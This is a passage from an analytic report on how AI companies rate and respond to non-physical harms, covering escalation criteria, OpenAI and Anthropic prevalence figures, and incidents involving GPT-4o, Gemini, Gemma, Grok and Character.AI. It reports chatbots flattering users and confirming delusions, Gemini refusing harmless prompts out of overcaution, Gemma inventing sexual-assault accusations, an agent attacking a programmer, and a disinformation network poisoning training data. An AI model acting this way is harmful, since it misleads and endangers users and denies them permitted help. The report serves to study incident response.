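Veitch and colleagues recorded the resources each attacker needed but did not rate severity. Physical harm, psychological harm and sexual images made or shared without consent generally required no more than an ordinary person's resources. Discrimination mostly required those of a government or a large company. They warn readers not to treat their counts as rates.

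They generally included an incident only if the news article stated that someone had suffered harm. They made an exception for non-consensual sexual images, targeted advertising and mass surveillance, because articles often did not describe the harm in concrete terms. Anyone who rates severity from such articles, including a language model, therefore has little evidence to use.

The count of discrimination cases has a similar problem. Veitch and colleagues found only nine, because they counted discrimination only when an article explicitly mentioned it, and they say this figure is probably too low. For example, they did not count apps that make fake nudes, even though most such apps explicitly target women.

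### Which incidents get recorded

An incident enters the AI Incident Database only if someone submits a report and an editor accepts it. The database's guide for editors requires a specific event and a harm that is "more than ordinary friction". These requirements keep out trivial complaints, but they also exclude harms too diffuse to be tied to any one event.

Jiao and colleagues found that sudden, alarming events and those that lead to legal action are more likely to be reported publicly. Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist can write about, so the researchers think such harms are more common than their counts suggest. They also note that every incident reached them through a journalist, regulator, company or someone involved in a lawsuit, and none of the records contains a child's own account.

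Selective reporting can make a harm look both rarer and more severe than it is. In one of Jiao and colleagues' incidents, a robot knocked over a child in a shopping centre. Bystanders can see a fall, so it may reach the news even if the child is barely hurt. A teenager's distress after talking to a chatbot may reach the news only if there is a lawsuit or a death. If so, the recorded psychological cases are unusually bad, and their average severity rating will be higher than it would be if all such harm were recorded.

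For this reason, figures on severity among harmed people would be hard to interpret even if they were available. If psychological harm had a higher average rating than physical harm, the scale might overrate psychological harm, or the press might have reported only the worst cases of it. To tell which, researchers would need incidents from a source other than the news, such as a random sample of the complaints a company receives.

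## What happens to small harms done to very many people?

A scale that rates one event at a time can miss a large total harm. Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and the new version tends to tell users who mention an argument at home that their partner is manipulating them. Users who believe it have a week of distress and lost sleep, which is level 2 on the company's four-level scale.

| Month | People distressed | Level of each case | Highest level |
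|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| March | 1,200 | 2 | 2 |
| June | 40,000 | 2 | 2 |

The rating stays the same even when the number of people affected rises a thousandfold. If one user has a breakdown and goes to hospital, her case is rated 3, so the company calls engineers at once while the other 40,000 cases wait in the queue.

Some rankings like this are defensible. Many people would save one life before curing any number of mild headaches. But nobody at this company compared the 40,000 with the one, because the 40,000 never appeared as a single item.

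Severity levels are ordinal, which means they rank harms without measuring how much worse one level is than the next, so staff can't add them up to get the total harm. They can still count people within a level, since harming 40,000 people at level 2 is worse than harming 40. But first someone has to recognise the cases as one incident, which is difficult if users don't report them. Users who believe what a chatbot said about their partner, for example, have no reason to complain.

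### Eight criteria

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested how well a set of rules catches such cases. The rules are for deciding when an incident needs several countries to respond together, which is not the decision a company faces, but they use the five-level severity scale from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The researchers started with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and kept eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

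1. **Cause.** Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. **Scope.** Do the rules exclude this area, such as military use?
3. **Immediate danger.** Did an AI give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a dangerous model, or has the developer lost control of a system? Any of these means escalation, even before harm occurs.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor rates the whole group together.
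5. **Severity.** Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 in any one of ten categories? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders in a way that needs action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Could an averted incident have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure occur in other systems? If so, send an alert.

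The fourth criterion deals with small harms to many people by grouping incidents that share a cause. Incidents count as related if they come from the same model or component within about 30 days, from similar uses or groups of users within 60 days, or from the same behaviour in different companies' models within 90 days. There is a precedent in European financial regulation, which requires firms to combine related computer failures over a rolling six-month period.

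The cases in the invented example all come from one update, so they would form one group. A company can usually find a technical cause like that in its own records, but it cannot see that a rival's chatbot has begun telling people the same thing. Gomez and colleagues therefore think a central body would have to look for patterns across companies. The time limits can also leave related cases ungrouped, because the rules have no way to reopen a group once its limit has passed. Investigators linked several Russian influence operations months or years after they happened.

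### Ten incidents

The researchers did a walkthrough, applying the criteria one by one to a real incident and noting where the result was unclear or odd. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result would differ.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Level 4 severity |
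| Grok users mass-produced sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm in several countries |
| An AI agent platform left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Harm in several countries |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
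| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not tell police about violent chats before a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 as a group |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 as a group |

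The two Russian cases injured no one but reached the top levels because they harmed democratic norms and spread malicious content. The top of the scale can therefore include non-physical harm to whole societies, as the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues also found.

The severity scale worked much worse for distress and degradation. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. Because the scale can't combine categories, scoring level 3 in several counts the same as scoring it in one. They call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. Both incidents escalated only because of the sixth criterion, which concerns other countries. A company that used the severity scale without that criterion would leave both at level 3.

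The evidence on spread was also uneven. Twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations into the Grok images. For psychological harm, the lawsuits, hospital admissions and case reports came mostly from the United States, and the researchers inferred harm elsewhere because people use the same chatbots worldwide.

### Did grouping raise the rating?

Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues describe the same two incidents differently.

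| Part of the paper | Grok images | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of the severity scale | Level 3 in several categories | Level 3 in several categories |
| Discussion of cumulative harm | Caught by the severity criterion once grouped | No level given |
| Findings | Level 2 to 3 for one image, 4 to 5 for all of them | Each case below the threshold, with a significant total |
| Step-by-step results | Level 3 as a group, escalated for spread | Level 4 as a group, escalated for spread |

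Part of the tension is only apparent, because grouping adds up events within a category. It can raise a rating from 2 to 3, but it doesn't combine a 3 for content with a 3 for privacy. However, the Grok images can't be both level 3 and level 4 as a group. If the psychological harm was level 4, it should have escalated at the fifth criterion, and the sixth wasn't needed.

The wording of the scale may explain the disagreement. In the version Saeri and colleagues published, level 4 for malicious content starts with large "coordinated" attacks. Grok's users acted separately, so on a literal reading their images stay at level 3 however many there are. An assessor who cares more about the total number of images would choose level 4. For chatbots, the reported deaths fit level 3, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. Distress among hundreds of thousands of users might reach level 4 in the rights column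 if it counts as a rights violation.

Grouping gives the assessor a total to rate, but the rating still depends on whether the scale describes that total. Combining categories would again mean scoring one fake nude several times.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often any of this happens, and only these two involved distress or degradation on a large scale. The researchers chose cases to cover different risks and to find weak points. They made all the ratings themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Some of their decisions are hard to match to their criteria. They discarded the military case as out of scope, though their second criterion excludes no areas, and they counted the attack on the programmer as reputational harm, which is not one of the scale's ten categories. They recommend repeating the exercise with policymakers, companies and the public.

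### Harm with no start date

Psychological harm from chatbots is also difficult to rate because nobody can say when the incident began. Gomez and colleagues call it a standing condition, meaning harm that continues across a large population without a clear start, end or single event. The slow spread of false information through training data is another example.

Rules written for single events work badly for ongoing harms. A chatbot used worldwide will probably always be harming people in two countries, so it will always meet the sixth criterion. If officials escalate the harm every week, escalation becomes meaningless, but if they treat it as normal, they may not notice when it gets worse.

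It is also hard to show what the AI caused. Usually nobody can tell whether a particular user would have become delusional without a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking instead whether people who have a certain kind of conversation come to harm more often than a baseline rate would predict.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the main source on how common such distress is among chatbot users. It estimates how many people and messages show three kinds of warning sign in a given week.

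| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two percentages, 0.07% for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for suicidal planning, into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's post gives only the percentages. Because the groups overlap, between 0.15% and 0.22% of users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Gomez and colleagues wrongly describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts.

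OpenAI warns that its figures include false positives. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

More importantly, these are signs seen in users, and they don't establish that ChatGPT harmed anyone. A man who is already manic may open ChatGPT and get good advice to call his doctor. He would count toward the 0.07% even though the product helped him. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT, unlike mania, can't exist without the product, but it doesn't leave every user worse off.

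To estimate the harm, outsiders would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly to these users and what happened to them afterwards. OpenAI says an update cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by about 65% for mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It doesn't give the rates before or after. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of responses falling short if the rate had been 10%, or 0.35% if it had been 1%. OpenAI publishes scores on test conversations, such as 92% for mental health, but it chose those conversations because they were difficult, so they don't represent ordinary use.

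Gomez and colleagues still used these October 2025 estimates in April 2026. OpenAI had warned that later figures might not be comparable with them as its methods changed.

### Anthropic's study of Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what a chatbot does by having language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The models rated three ways a conversation could disempower a user, each on a four-level scale from none to severe: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, and making personal decisions for them.

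The most common severe rating was for potential to distort reality, which includes confirming a delusion or giving fabricated information. Anthropic found it in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that ordinary technical glitches proved somebody was stalking them. The researchers rated the user's vulnerability separately from Claude's conduct and found it severe in about 1 conversation in 300. OpenAI's estimates of users do not separate the two.

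"Potential" means that a conversation could have distorted someone's beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that it had done so, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, some of them saying that "it wasn't me". The two groups may overlap. The researchers looked for actual harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 doesn't give the share of severe cases that did harm.

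Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of actual harm are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. They also could not follow users from one conversation to the next, and they point out that small distortions can build up in one person. A study of single conversations will miss this buildup, as would a triage team that reads complaints one at a time.

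The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would pass it on every case except the severe ones.

The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. This figure is illustrative, since it assumes that another company's model and users would behave like Claude's, which the researchers doubt.

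The researchers also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues cite this rise as if it came from the 1.5 million conversations, but it comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had chosen to rate. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix may have changed over the year. Part of the rise came from more conversations about personal subjects, but moderate and severe cases also became more common within those subjects. The researchers could not identify the cause.

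In the same sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of these cases, and one that relies on user ratings may count them as successes.

### Monitoring against a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose treating standing conditions as banks treat fraud. A large bank loses money to fraud every day, so it compares losses with a baseline and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance, rather than opening a new investigation each day because fraud exists. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable, though that rule concerns interruptions, which have a start, unlike standing conditions.

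For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million weekly users, and for the past year it has confirmed a delusion for about 0.020% of them each week, or 10,000 people. The company decides to open an incident if the rate stays more than 20% above that baseline (above 0.024%) for three weeks in a row. It releases a new model at the start of week 2.

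| Week | Rate | People affected | Above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021% | 10,500 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.025% | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.026% | 13,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.027% | 13,500 | 3,500 |

The trigger fires at the end of week 4. Staff now have an event with a start date, a suspected cause and a size. There were about 9,000 more cases than usual over three weeks, though some people may be counted more than once. Staff can rate the event, assign it to someone and write a postmortem.

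A trigger based only on the rate of harm can miss an increase in the number of people affected. If the number of users doubles while the rate stays at 0.020%, the chatbot affects 20,000 people a week without setting off the trigger, so the company also needs a limit on the number of people affected. The trigger can also miss a slow rise in the rate. If the company keeps recalculating its baseline from the previous 12 weeks and the rate grows by 1% a week, the rate will never be more than about 7% above the baseline, even though it will have risen by about two-thirds after a year. The company could detect this rise by using a fixed baseline.

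### Who sets the tolerance?

A baseline records the usual level of harm, which may already be too high. In the example, the company does nothing about the first 10,000 people a week, and only a separate judgement about what level is acceptable could change that. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado list acceptable baselines and the rate of change that should trigger escalation among the things that still need to be defined.

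Public incident records can't easily supply a baseline. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, note that incident counts also depend on how widely people use a system, how late reports arrive and how much press coverage incidents get. They used the AI Incident Database to judge which phase of an epidemic-style cycle driverless-car incidents were in, then did the same with California's mandatory reports. The two sets of results agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

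Companies have better data, but their figures are not comparable with each other. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, while Anthropic's 0.076% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs. The unit alone makes a large difference, since OpenAI's rate is seven times lower when it counts messages instead of users.

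Without a common standard, each company sets its own limit. Gomez and colleagues read the published rates as levels that the companies already consider acceptable. That is unfair to OpenAI at least, which published its estimates while announcing changes meant to improve ChatGPT's responses. But a company that sets its own limit has a reason to set it high, because most of the harm from a user's delusion falls on the user and their family. Banks, by contrast, often cover fraud losses themselves. Publishing the rates would help, although a company that got better at detecting delusions would report more of them and could look worse than a rival that had barely looked for them.

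## What have companies done after non-physical incidents?

Companies almost never publish the severity level they gave an incident, but their next steps are often public. A company that pulls a product within hours evidently thought the problem was urgent, and one that publishes a long postmortem thought it was worth studying. These actions are indirect evidence of how severe the company considered the harm, since it may rush to stop a slight harm that is easy to stop.

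Five measures make the cases easier to compare.

- Time to first action runs from the start of the harm to the first step that limited it. Where nobody knows when the harm started, the clock starts at the first public complaint.
- Withdrawal is how much of the product the company took away, and from whom.
- The public account can be a statement, which announces a step or apologises, an explanation, which also gives a cause, or a postmortem, which adds a timeline, the warnings that staff missed and the changes to come.
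- Lasting change means something still different months later, as opposed to a promise.
- Outside review means that somebody independent examined the incident, whether or not the company invited them.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

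OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short. In it, the company admitted that sycophantic answers can "cause distress", blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback, and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the account lacked substance, but he was more struck that OpenAI had written about the problem at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about it.

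The longer account followed on 2 May, and Willison compared it to a good postmortem for an outage. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

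Before the rollback, the OpenAI safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure the problem perfectly or trial users liked the model.

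This is the clearest public case of a company giving a non-physical harm more weight in its own procedures. It is also relevant to the suspicion that severity scales favour losses a company can count, since OpenAI concluded that it had trusted a countable signal too much. But OpenAI didn't say how sycophantic a model must be before staff hold it back, who decides, or what severity level the April incident got. It also didn't estimate how many people the update had distressed.

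In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

The rollback achieved less than it seemed to. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so in his last days he was presumably using the version that OpenAI later restored as "more balanced". OpenAI had measured the update against its previous model, so the comparison would not have revealed a problem that both versions shared.

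### Google's two withdrawals

Google's Gemini app began making pictures of people in early February 2024. It inaccurately placed people of various ethnicities in historical scenes and often left out white people. The pictures went viral, and Google switched the feature off the same week, on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. Raghavan called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong" and conceded that some were offensive. "Embarrassing" describes damage to Google's reputation better than harm to any group, so the post doesn't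 make clear which of the two Google was reacting to.

Google let paying subscribers make pictures of people again at the end of August 2024, using a newer image model. It had kept this prominent feature off for six months over a harm that targeted a group and had no individual victim. The length of the pause may reflect how hard the fault was to fix more than how severe Google thought it was.

The second withdrawal was much narrower and involved Gemma, a family of models that Google releases for developers to download and build on. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told a Google executive that Gemma had generated false child rape accusations against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. She then learned that Gemma had also generated a false sexual assault allegation against her. It involved a state trooper, gave the wrong year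 for a campaign, and included links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn (2025) described this in a letter to Google's chief executive and demanded written answers within a week.

Her office published the letter on Friday 31 October. Hours later, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant it for factual questions (quoted in Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). This implies that the problem was people outside that intended group using the model.

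Developers could still get Gemma elsewhere, and the many copies they already had kept working. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, made this complaint three weeks later. The senator also pointed out that Gemini invented nothing when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent such answers. Her letter is the main public source for Google's reply. By her account, Google described hallucinations as inherent to all such models.

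### Grok's posts and Grok's pictures

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software behind Grok's account on X. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. xAI stopped Grok's replies the next day, after the change had been live for 16 hours.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Two days later, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and gave a different explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said an update had brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it repeated the hatred already in the thread. xAI deleted the old code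 and published Grok's new instructions.

xAI's apology is written like an outage report, with a start time, a duration and the faulty lines. The Decoder considered it a flimsy excuse, because xAI disclosed little about how it trained Grok and because Musk had openly wanted a chatbot trained on "politically incorrect facts". If that criticism is right, xAI explained how the instructions got into Grok but not why anyone had written them.

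Six months later the company moved much more slowly. The sexualised pictures of women and children began to appear in late December 2025. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that at the start of January, X's safety team put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. The company introduced restrictions in stages, between government actions.

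| Date in January 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British media regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline | Only paying users can edit images by tagging Grok on X |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California announces an investigation | Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users |

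The 9 January restriction still let people use Grok's separate app and website without paying (PiunikaWeb, 2026). xAI required payment to stop anonymous abuse. That approach focuses on tracing offenders, and having their card details does not help the women in the pictures.

The announcement of 14 January also said that X would stop users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The company based this limit on the law rather than the harm, since the person in the picture is injured equally whether or not the jurisdiction bans such images.

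The restrictions may not have worked well. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) mentioned several reports that people could still digitally undress others with Grok on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Ofcom's case was still open in the autumn. According to Digital Policy Alert, the regulator narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints.

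X had also rated the risk beforehand. European law makes very large platforms assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". That rating combined a grave harm with a supposedly small likelihood, because X had concluded that its controls kept the risk managed. Vergnolle cites an estimate that people then used Grok to make at least 23,000 such images. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

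### Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother sued on 22 October 2024. The same day, the company announced a model less likely to show minors sensitive content, a notice after an hour's use, and a clearer reminder that the characters were not real. Shortly before the lawsuit, it had added a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide helpline.

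In December 2024, two Texas families sued a chatbot company. One alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their son to harm himself, and the other that their young daughter had received sexual messages. Within days, the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.

Character.AI took its largest step on 29 October 2025, a year after the first suit, when it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Before the announcement, more families had sued and US regulators had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators and to news reports. It never published a postmortem on Setzer's death. In January 2026 it and Google, a co-defendant with close business ties to it, agreed to settle several of the families' cases, so no trial in those cases will establish what staff knew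 or how they had rated earlier complaints.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because the harm is clearly physical. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was badly hurt.

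Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks. California suspended its permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless service in the rest of the country two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, published a long report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by outside engineers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

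No case of distress or defamation described here led to anything comparable. But much of the scrutiny of Cruise concerned its honesty. In the first meetings with regulators, Cruise staff played a video of the crash, sometimes over a faulty connection, and didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. If staff had described the dragging on the first day, the company might have survived despite the woman's injury.

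In November 2026 several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported that month. City rides continued. The risk of injury was enough to stop a profitable service, at least after a regulator had stepped in.

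### The cases side by side

| Incident | Time to first action | Withdrawn | Public account | Lasting change | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days | The whole update | Postmortem | New safety tests for distress and reliance | None published |
| Gemini pictures, 2024 | About 3 weeks, within days of going viral | Pictures of people, for six months | Explanation | Feature rebuilt on a new model | None published |
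| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | 16 hours | Replies on X, briefly | Explanation with a timeline | Instructions made public | None published |
| Grok's sexualised pictures, 2026 | About 2 weeks | Some editing and generation of pictures | Statements | Doubtful | Regulators in several countries |
| Gemma's false accusations, 2025 | 2 days after the hearing | Access through one website | Statement | Unclear | A senator's questions |
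| Character.AI, 2024–25 | Under 8 months after the death | Open-ended chat for minors, a year after the first suit | Statements | Ban on chat for minors | Lawsuits and a federal inquiry |
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days, on a regulator's order | All driverless service | Postmortem by a law firm | Recall, then closure | Engineers, regulators and prosecutors |
| Waymo, 2026 | After a regulator's order | Freeway rides | Statement | Too early to tell | California |

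The times in this table tend to be shorter for harms that appear all at once. Anyone on X could see Grok praise Hitler, but when a boy withdrew into conversations with a chatbot, hardly anyone outside his family could have noticed.

Cruise took longer to stop its cars after a bodily injury than OpenAI, Google or xAI took to respond to text and pictures that had injured nobody. Bodily injury did bring more outside review, but the 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also led to long public investigations, although nobody was injured. Car companies and security teams both have established routines for investigating failures. Car companies also have a regulator that can suspend a permit, while in most places a chatbot needs no such permit.

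### What explains a fast response?

The sexualised pictures of children and the death of a teenager drew two of the slowest responses among the non-physical cases, though they should have drawn the quickest if severity decided how fast companies act. The companies may have rated both cases as grave and then taken time over difficult fixes, but that is hard to believe of the pictures. Google had shown two years earlier that a company can simply stop its AI from generating pictures of people, and xAI chose to start by charging for them.

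Publicity fits the companies' responses better. Gemini's picture feature had been running for about three weeks when Google turned it off, the same week its pictures went viral. Google removed Gemma two days after the hearing, but within hours of the senator publishing her letter. OpenAI's case is less clear. It says that user feedback and its own monitoring showed the problem by Sunday, so it might have rolled back the update even without press attention. Press interest is probably a better explanation for the two public accounts it wrote in a week than for the rollback.

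This evidence is limited because every case in the table made the news. Companies may have quietly withdrawn other models over distress that no journalist heard about, and the table cannot include those cases. Publicity also does not always prompt a strong response at first. The Grok pictures were among the most widely reported AI incidents of the winter, and the company first responded by warning its users.

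Google received similar complaints from two people, which allows a more direct test of whether a complainant's power affects the response. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) gives Starbuck's account, which the Delaware court assumed to be true only to decide whether his case could go ahead. In December 2023 he told Google in a public post that its chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained again in February 2024, and the employee wrote back that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's lawyers received two letters from him in the summer of 2025. His legal complaint lists 22 false statements dated after those letters, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal conviction.

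He sued on 22 October 2025. According to PPC Land, Google replied that his claims mostly concerned mistakes by Bard "that we addressed in 2023". That is hard to reconcile with 22 statements dated 2025. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Claims Journal (2026).

By his account, Starbuck complained for 22 months while the false claims continued, whereas a senator got Google to take down a model on the day she published her letter. But the cases differ in more than who complained. Google lost little by taking Gemma off a developers' website, while Starbuck's complaints concerned several products, including Gemini, its main chatbot. His lawsuit, filed nine days before Google withdrew Gemma, may also have contributed to the withdrawal. Starbuck had a large following, and a Google employee answered his first post within a day, while someone less prominent with the same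 complaint would have had to use the feedback form.

Legal exposure seems to matter most for the steps that cost a company money. Character.AI stopped offering its core product to teenagers only after a year of lawsuits. X restricted paid picture editing on the day California announced its investigation, and applied one of its limits only where the pictures were illegal. But the sycophancy rollback came before any lawsuit over the update, so a company can withdraw an update quickly without fear of the courts.

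Lawsuits may also make companies disclose less. OpenAI described ignored warnings in detail before any family had sued it over a death. Character.AI, which was facing such a suit, published lists of new features but didn't explain what had gone wrong. Lawyers would probably advise against publishing a postmortem that plaintiffs could use. If this is the reason, outsiders will learn least about the psychological harms that lead to the gravest allegations.

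How quickly companies acted depended a good deal on how easily they could reverse course. OpenAI had a previous version ready, xAI could silence one account, and Google could remove Gemma from a menu. Character.AI had no earlier, safer form of companionship for teenagers to go back to. But technical ease doesn't explain everything, because image generation was about equally easy to switch off in Gemini and Grok. The companies differed in how much they wanted the feature. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode, and Vergnolle argues that the company removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Inaccurate pictures of historical figures had no commercial appeal for Google.

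In all eight cases, it is plausible that public attention or a regulator prompted the company to act, and that the cost of withdrawal then determined how far it went. Severity may still matter indirectly, since journalists and regulators pay more attention to worse harms. In that case, outsiders would effectively be rating the incident, and the company's own rubric would matter mainly for complaints that no outsider notices.

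### Did it take a death?

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update over flattery, distress and bad advice, four months before the Raines filed their suit. So at least one company has acted quickly on psychological harm without a publicly alleged death. Withdrawing the update was easy because a replacement already existed and the update was only days old.

The more expensive steps came later, around the time the companies were sued. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the Raines' suit and released them at the end of September 2025. Character.AI announced safety measures in October 2024, on the day Setzer's mother sued. It announced more that December, after a suit over self-harm and sexual messages in which nobody had died. This suggests that those harms also influenced the company, but it was already defending itself over a death and may have been preparing the changes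 for weeks. The public record doesn't show how Character.AI treated ordinary complaints of dependence or distress before October 2024.

After a death, the family has a claim that courts take seriously, journalists have a single event to report, and many scales count the case as physical harm. We cannot separate these effects by timing alone. OpenAI's second account of the sycophantic update offers a hint from before the lawsuits. In April 2025, the company was already testing how its models answered questions about suicide before each launch, but its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

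## Which non-physical harms must companies report as serious?

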